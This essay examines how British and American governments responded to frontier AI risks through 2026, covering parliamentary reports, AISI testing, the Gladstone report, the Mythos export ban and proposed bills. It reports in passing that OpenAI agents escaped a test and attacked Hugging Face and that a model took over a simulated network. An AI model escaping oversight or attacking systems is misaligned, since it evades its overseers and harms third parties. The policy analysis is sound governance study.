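In August 2023 the House of Commons technology committee recommended a "tightly focused" AI law, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The committee warned that if ministers left it out of that November's legislative programme, the coming election would delay any law until the end of 2025, but Sunak's government did not include it.

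Labour then promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and made a similar commitment after winning the election. It has not introduced that legislation, and the date in the committee's warning passed a year ago. As Rough notes, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some rules on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power by October 2026.

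Nobody had found that the risks had shrunk, but ministers were under pressure from people who thought the government already worried too much. ITPro covered a House of Lords committee report in early 2024 under the headline *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. The committee wanted more computing infrastructure, more support for start-ups and perhaps a state-owned language model.

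Politics also explains why Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the name to the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. A few days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised excessive concern about safety, and Britain and the United States had declined to sign the closing statement. In June the United States also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name.

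Kyle had no new evidence that biased models did less harm than before. But the change affected the institute's work less than its name suggests, because AISI had tested models for hacking and biological risks from the start and still studies loss of control.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the October measures

The British measures of 12 October 2026 have a much clearer origin. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the new minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked which rules required companies to report such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

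Three days later Narayan told the Commons that agents were increasingly able to act on their own. At the end of the month he said that testing was "good but clearly insufficient", as Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. In October he announced a package of measures. The table, based on the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), shows their status at the time.

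| Measure | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to find flaws in government systems | Two pilots had helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities; the government would extend them |
| Prepare for major incidents with AI agents | AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had started work |
| Strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The government would explore changes, including for loss of control |
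| Report near misses | The government would look at how this could work |
| Check companies' claims about their models | Details to follow in the coming months |

Only the pilots had produced results. The cyber bill is the only measure that could soon create legal duties, but these would fall mainly on organisations that run essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, and on some of their suppliers. If an AI agent shut down a British hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report it, but the bill was not designed to make an American developer tell the British government that its agents had escaped from a test in California.

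Near-miss reporting could add a lot of information at little cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents escape from tests 40 times a year and one escape in 200 causes serious harm. Officials who hear only about serious harm would wait five years, on average, for their first case. With near-miss reports, they would have 40 cases to study after one year. Airlines and air traffic controllers have shared near misses for decades for this reason. Companies have to report honestly, though, and a company that expects a fine or a bad headline for each report will file fewer.

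The team for incidents with AI agents would fill a gap in ordinary emergency planning, which does not cover loss of control. Rough presents the team as a response to the summer's incidents, which explain the timing of the whole package better than any assessment does. AISI's earlier work helped the government design the response faster, because it already had people who had seen agents misbehave.

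Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and spread responsibility for technology across the government, according to Ball (2026) in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. He abolished the technology department, and in September ministers admitted that parts of it had yet to be reassigned, as Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. Four days before the October announcement, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government couldn't agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

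Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was a request, because British ministers have no specific power to stop a release.

### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up that problem in *Guardrails for growth*, which it published on 18 November, five weeks after its first hearing with former employees of the AI companies. The report identified ten gaps in the British framework. Three of them are that the country has no defined risk thresholds, no statutory power to get access to models and no power to restrict or halt their use.

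The others concern companies' obligations and who can enforce them. No one is required to verify companies' safety claims independently, and companies do not have to report incidents or produce evidence of safety before release. Controls on their use of unreleased models are too weak, and so are the safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee also wants clearer liability for harm and better protection for whistleblowers.

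AISI can report that a model took over a simulated company network in 12 runs out of 12. No British rule sets out whether such a model is too dangerous to release, so ministers have to decide each case anew. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set their own risk thresholds, which lets the companies that profit from taking the risk decide how much is acceptable. The committee argues that this decision belongs to the government, which answers to Parliament.

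Britain has set such limits for other dangers. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the accident was estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The specialists in the Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over five years, or about 4.7% a year, which is equivalent to once in 21 years. Even if the true risk were a fiftieth of their estimate, it would be nearly five times the industrial limit.

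The comparison is loose, because the specialists were judging all the world's AI rather than one site, and some of them may have been thinking of financial losses. But it still shows why ministers might avoid setting a numerical limit on risk. A limit as strict as the industrial one could rule out models that companies already sell, and a much looser one would be hard to defend after an accident. A threshold based on capability would be easier to apply. For example, the law could say that a developer may not release a model that can reliably take over a well-defended network until its safeguards have withstood attacks by AISI's staff for a set period.

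AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November because OpenAI allowed it to. A statutory power of access could set how long testers get and require companies to provide a version without safeguards. It could also cover models that companies use internally and may never release. The power would be hard to enforce because most of the companies are American and Britain's main threat would be to bar their products.

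Governments, as well as companies, could refuse to give Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to models. A US government order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from two Anthropic models. On its face, the order would include most of AISI's staff, and a British law on access could not have overridden it.

UK ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but only when a serious emergency has happened or is about to. A new power could let them stop an AI model on the basis of a test result. Its effect would depend on where the model was located.

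| Where the model runs | What a British order could achieve |
|---|---|
| A data centre in Britain | Shut it down |
| A company's servers abroad, with British customers | Cut off those customers, but not attackers in other countries |
| Inside a foreign company, before release | Nothing without help from that company or its government |
| Anywhere, because the developer has published the weights | Stop some British firms from using it; the copies remain |

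The last row shows why the committee lists irreversible releases as a separate gap. A power to stop the release of an open-weight model is useful only before publication, so it depends on earlier access to the model and on a threshold for intervening.

The committee wants British law to combine specific rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights and criminal penalties for misuse. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave an early indication of the government's reply on 6 December, when he told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and could cut Britain off from the newest models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* that he said this after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and from MI6,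 the foreign intelligence service.

Reynolds's objection concerned bargaining power, which tests of a model can't measure, rather than the warnings themselves. It has some merit because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, where the leading companies still sell their models under a stricter law. It is a stronger argument against a licensing system than against a few days of compulsory testing, since most of the leading companies already allow tests and would have little reason to leave over them.

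### The Gladstone report

In the United States, one alarming assessment had almost no effect on policy. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American company, published a study commissioned by the State Department. According to Claims Journal, the study found that advanced AI was creating dangers comparable to weapons of mass destruction, and that competition between the leading developers was a key cause. Spies might steal models from poorly protected companies and use them against the United States, and the companies might lose control of their own systems.

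Gladstone worked on its plan for a year and drew on conversations with 200 people, including officials from three countries and contacts inside the leading companies. It wanted the government to begin with temporary safeguards, such as export controls on the AI supply chain. These would give it time to build basic oversight, then a legal regime under a new regulatory agency, and finally international rules.

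Congress has not created the agency. The United States has tightened its controls on chip exports, but those controls began in 2022, so the policy did not originate with Gladstone's study. No published decision shows the study's influence, though some officials may have used it without saying so.

One obstacle was that the State Department, which commissioned the study, conducts foreign policy and has no authority over how American companies train their models. Gladstone's evidence also came largely from interviews, which a sceptical official could dismiss as opinion more easily than a model's failure in a test. The government then changed, and in January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests.

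Gladstone may still have been right. In 2026 American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, and OpenAI lost control of thousands of agents.

### What the NSA told Senator Warner

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at another committee's hearing for compulsory tests of AI models before release. He said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret networks.

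Nobody at the hearing could confirm this. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from an industry group, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now. Three days earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren had complained in a letter on the committee's website (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the administration's officials would not testify.

On social media, the remark soon became a claim that AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who had quoted Warner accurately, said on 21 June that the line had lost crucial context, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Two days later, an anonymous official told the Associated Press that the model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive systems within hours during a joint test by Anthropic and the intelligence agencies.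 The official said this didn't mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time (Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA declined to comment.

The difference matters because a real flaw can lead nowhere if other defences hold. Outsiders also don't know how many systems the agencies tested, what access the model had at the start, or how long a human team would have taken. AISI's tests that spring make it believable that Mythos found serious flaws quickly, but they aren't evidence for "almost all", which still rests on one senator's report of a private conversation.

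Trump signed an executive order on AI nine days before Warner spoke, so Warner's remark can't have caused it. The order set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agreed. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, defended the order to Warner as a good balance between innovation and safety, and denied that the White House had weakened earlier drafts. The NSA's tests may have influenced the order, but if so, the White House still chose a voluntary system after seeing them.

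### Nineteen days without Mythos

On 12 June, the day after the hearing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. The government let it restore them on 1 July.

Senator Warner's office (2026) says the department cited an undisclosed national security concern as the reason for the order, which people later described as a narrow finding about a jailbreak. This official reason did not connect the two events. Anthropic thought the concern didn't justify the order.

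Banning foreigners was a poor response to the discovery of a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, the order would have left that criminal with access. The ban makes more sense as an attempt to keep an advantage from China. More than 100 security experts also told the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026). If the experts were right, removing the models did little to hinder attackers, who had other tools, and deprived defenders of a good one.

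Some of those defenders worked for the government. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Domestic politics may have played a part too. Anthropic had objected to some military uses of its models, and earlier in the year the government had labelled it a supply chain risk. The NSA was nevertheless reportedly using Mythos for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The dispute with Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports both cases and argues that the United States now licenses models in practice, although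 the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

This assessment probably led to action within days. The public can't judge whether it should have, because the government never published the finding, the standard it applied or what had changed by 1 July.

### The task force and the bills

The administration has kept its testing framework just as private. In early November, it was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A developer therefore can't tell in advance what result would make it miss a release date.

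On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Between those dates, OpenAI's agents escaped again, and a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade reached 175 million views. Incidents and public alarm more likely explain Trump's shift than an official assessment does, since the government published none in that time. He still spoke of AI mainly as a contest with China that America had to win.

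Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The proposals differ in how much else they would require.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
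| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three proposals would write into law a power that the Commerce Department has already used through export controls. A company could then know the procedure and challenge a decision. None had passed by early December, and Trump told foreign leaders in November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

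Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. The length of the software tasks that the best models can complete grew about 180-fold in the 23 months to February 2026. At that pace, it would grow nearly 60-fold in those 18 months, so officials would have to write the rules for models that nobody has yet tested.

### Where findings get lost

A finding has to pass several obstacles before a government acts on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers detect 80% of dangerous capabilities before release. The responsible official learns of 70% of those, has an agreed rule for responding to half of the ones he or she learns of, and has the power to act in 40% of the remaining cases. The government then acts on 11% of dangerous capabilities. Perfect testing, the area in which Britain has mainly invested, would raise the figure only to 14%, while ensuring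 that the official always had the power to act would raise it to 28%.

Voluntary access can also affect what testers report, because an institute that needs a company's permission for its next test has a reason to soften its report on the last one. There is no public sign that AISI has softened its findings, and its account of the Astra models was critical. In her September letter, Onwurah raised a related concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had put in place.

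Secrecy can keep a finding from the people who would act on it, and countries can't learn from each other's accidents without hearing about them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, compared 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They used only public information, so a country with a good secret system would look unprepared, though such a system wouldn't warn other countries.

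Without an agreed threshold for action, officials tend to act when an incident makes inaction embarrassing. AISI first saw a model take over an entire simulated company in April 2026. British ministers announced their package of measures that October, after OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company.

Elections and reshuffles remove the people who commissioned an assessment or promised to act on it. Britain has had three prime ministers since the Bletchley summit. AISI survived all the changes, perhaps because an institute with staff and a budget is useful to a new minister from the first day. There was no staff to explain the Gladstone report to the next administration.

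### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

The events of June 2026 are the best recent argument for waiting before acting. The American government acted quickly on a finding that now looks minor, and about 200 firms lost their special access to Mythos. A few more false alarms could make companies and the public ignore a real danger. Early rules can also put the wrong criterion into law, as California did when it defined frontier models by an amount of compute that some of the best models no longer need. And a country that slows down alone may shift both the business and the danger to another country.

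Officials can at least estimate the cost of delaying a model's release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites figures suggesting AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Losing all of that for two weeks would cost nearly £1.5 billion. Holding back one model would cost far less, because firms could use competing models. Suppose the delay costs 5% of that sum, or £73 million, and the model might help someone do £10 billion of damage. If two more weeks of work on the safeguards would halve the chance of that damage, the expected savings would exceed the cost of the delay whenever the initial chance is above about 1.5%.

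Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance on present evidence, so sensible people will disagree about such a case. But by this calculation, governments should act at probabilities far below the near-certainty that proof would require.

Qiao and colleagues favour caution most when a mistake would be permanent. A government that wrongly delays a model can allow its release a fortnight later, but it can't recall dangerous weights once they are published. They therefore recommend that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, governments set capability thresholds, test for them before deployment, and keep a way to shut the system down. Reporting near misses and repairing government software would be worthwhile even if the worst fears are wrong, because both would help against ordinary failures and criminals.

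The June episode also seems a weaker argument against early action given how the government handled it. Commerce could have shown Anthropic the jailbreak, set a deadline for fixing it and restricted the model only if the company missed the deadline. With a published threshold, both sides would have known whether a narrow jailbreak was serious enough to act on.

The objection about acting alone is harder to answer. Reynolds and the committee agree that Britain can't manage these risks by itself, and the committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its 2027 G20 presidency. Burnham has offered Britain as an honest broker. But the White House has reportedly told G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global rules, and most of the companies a convention would have to cover are American.
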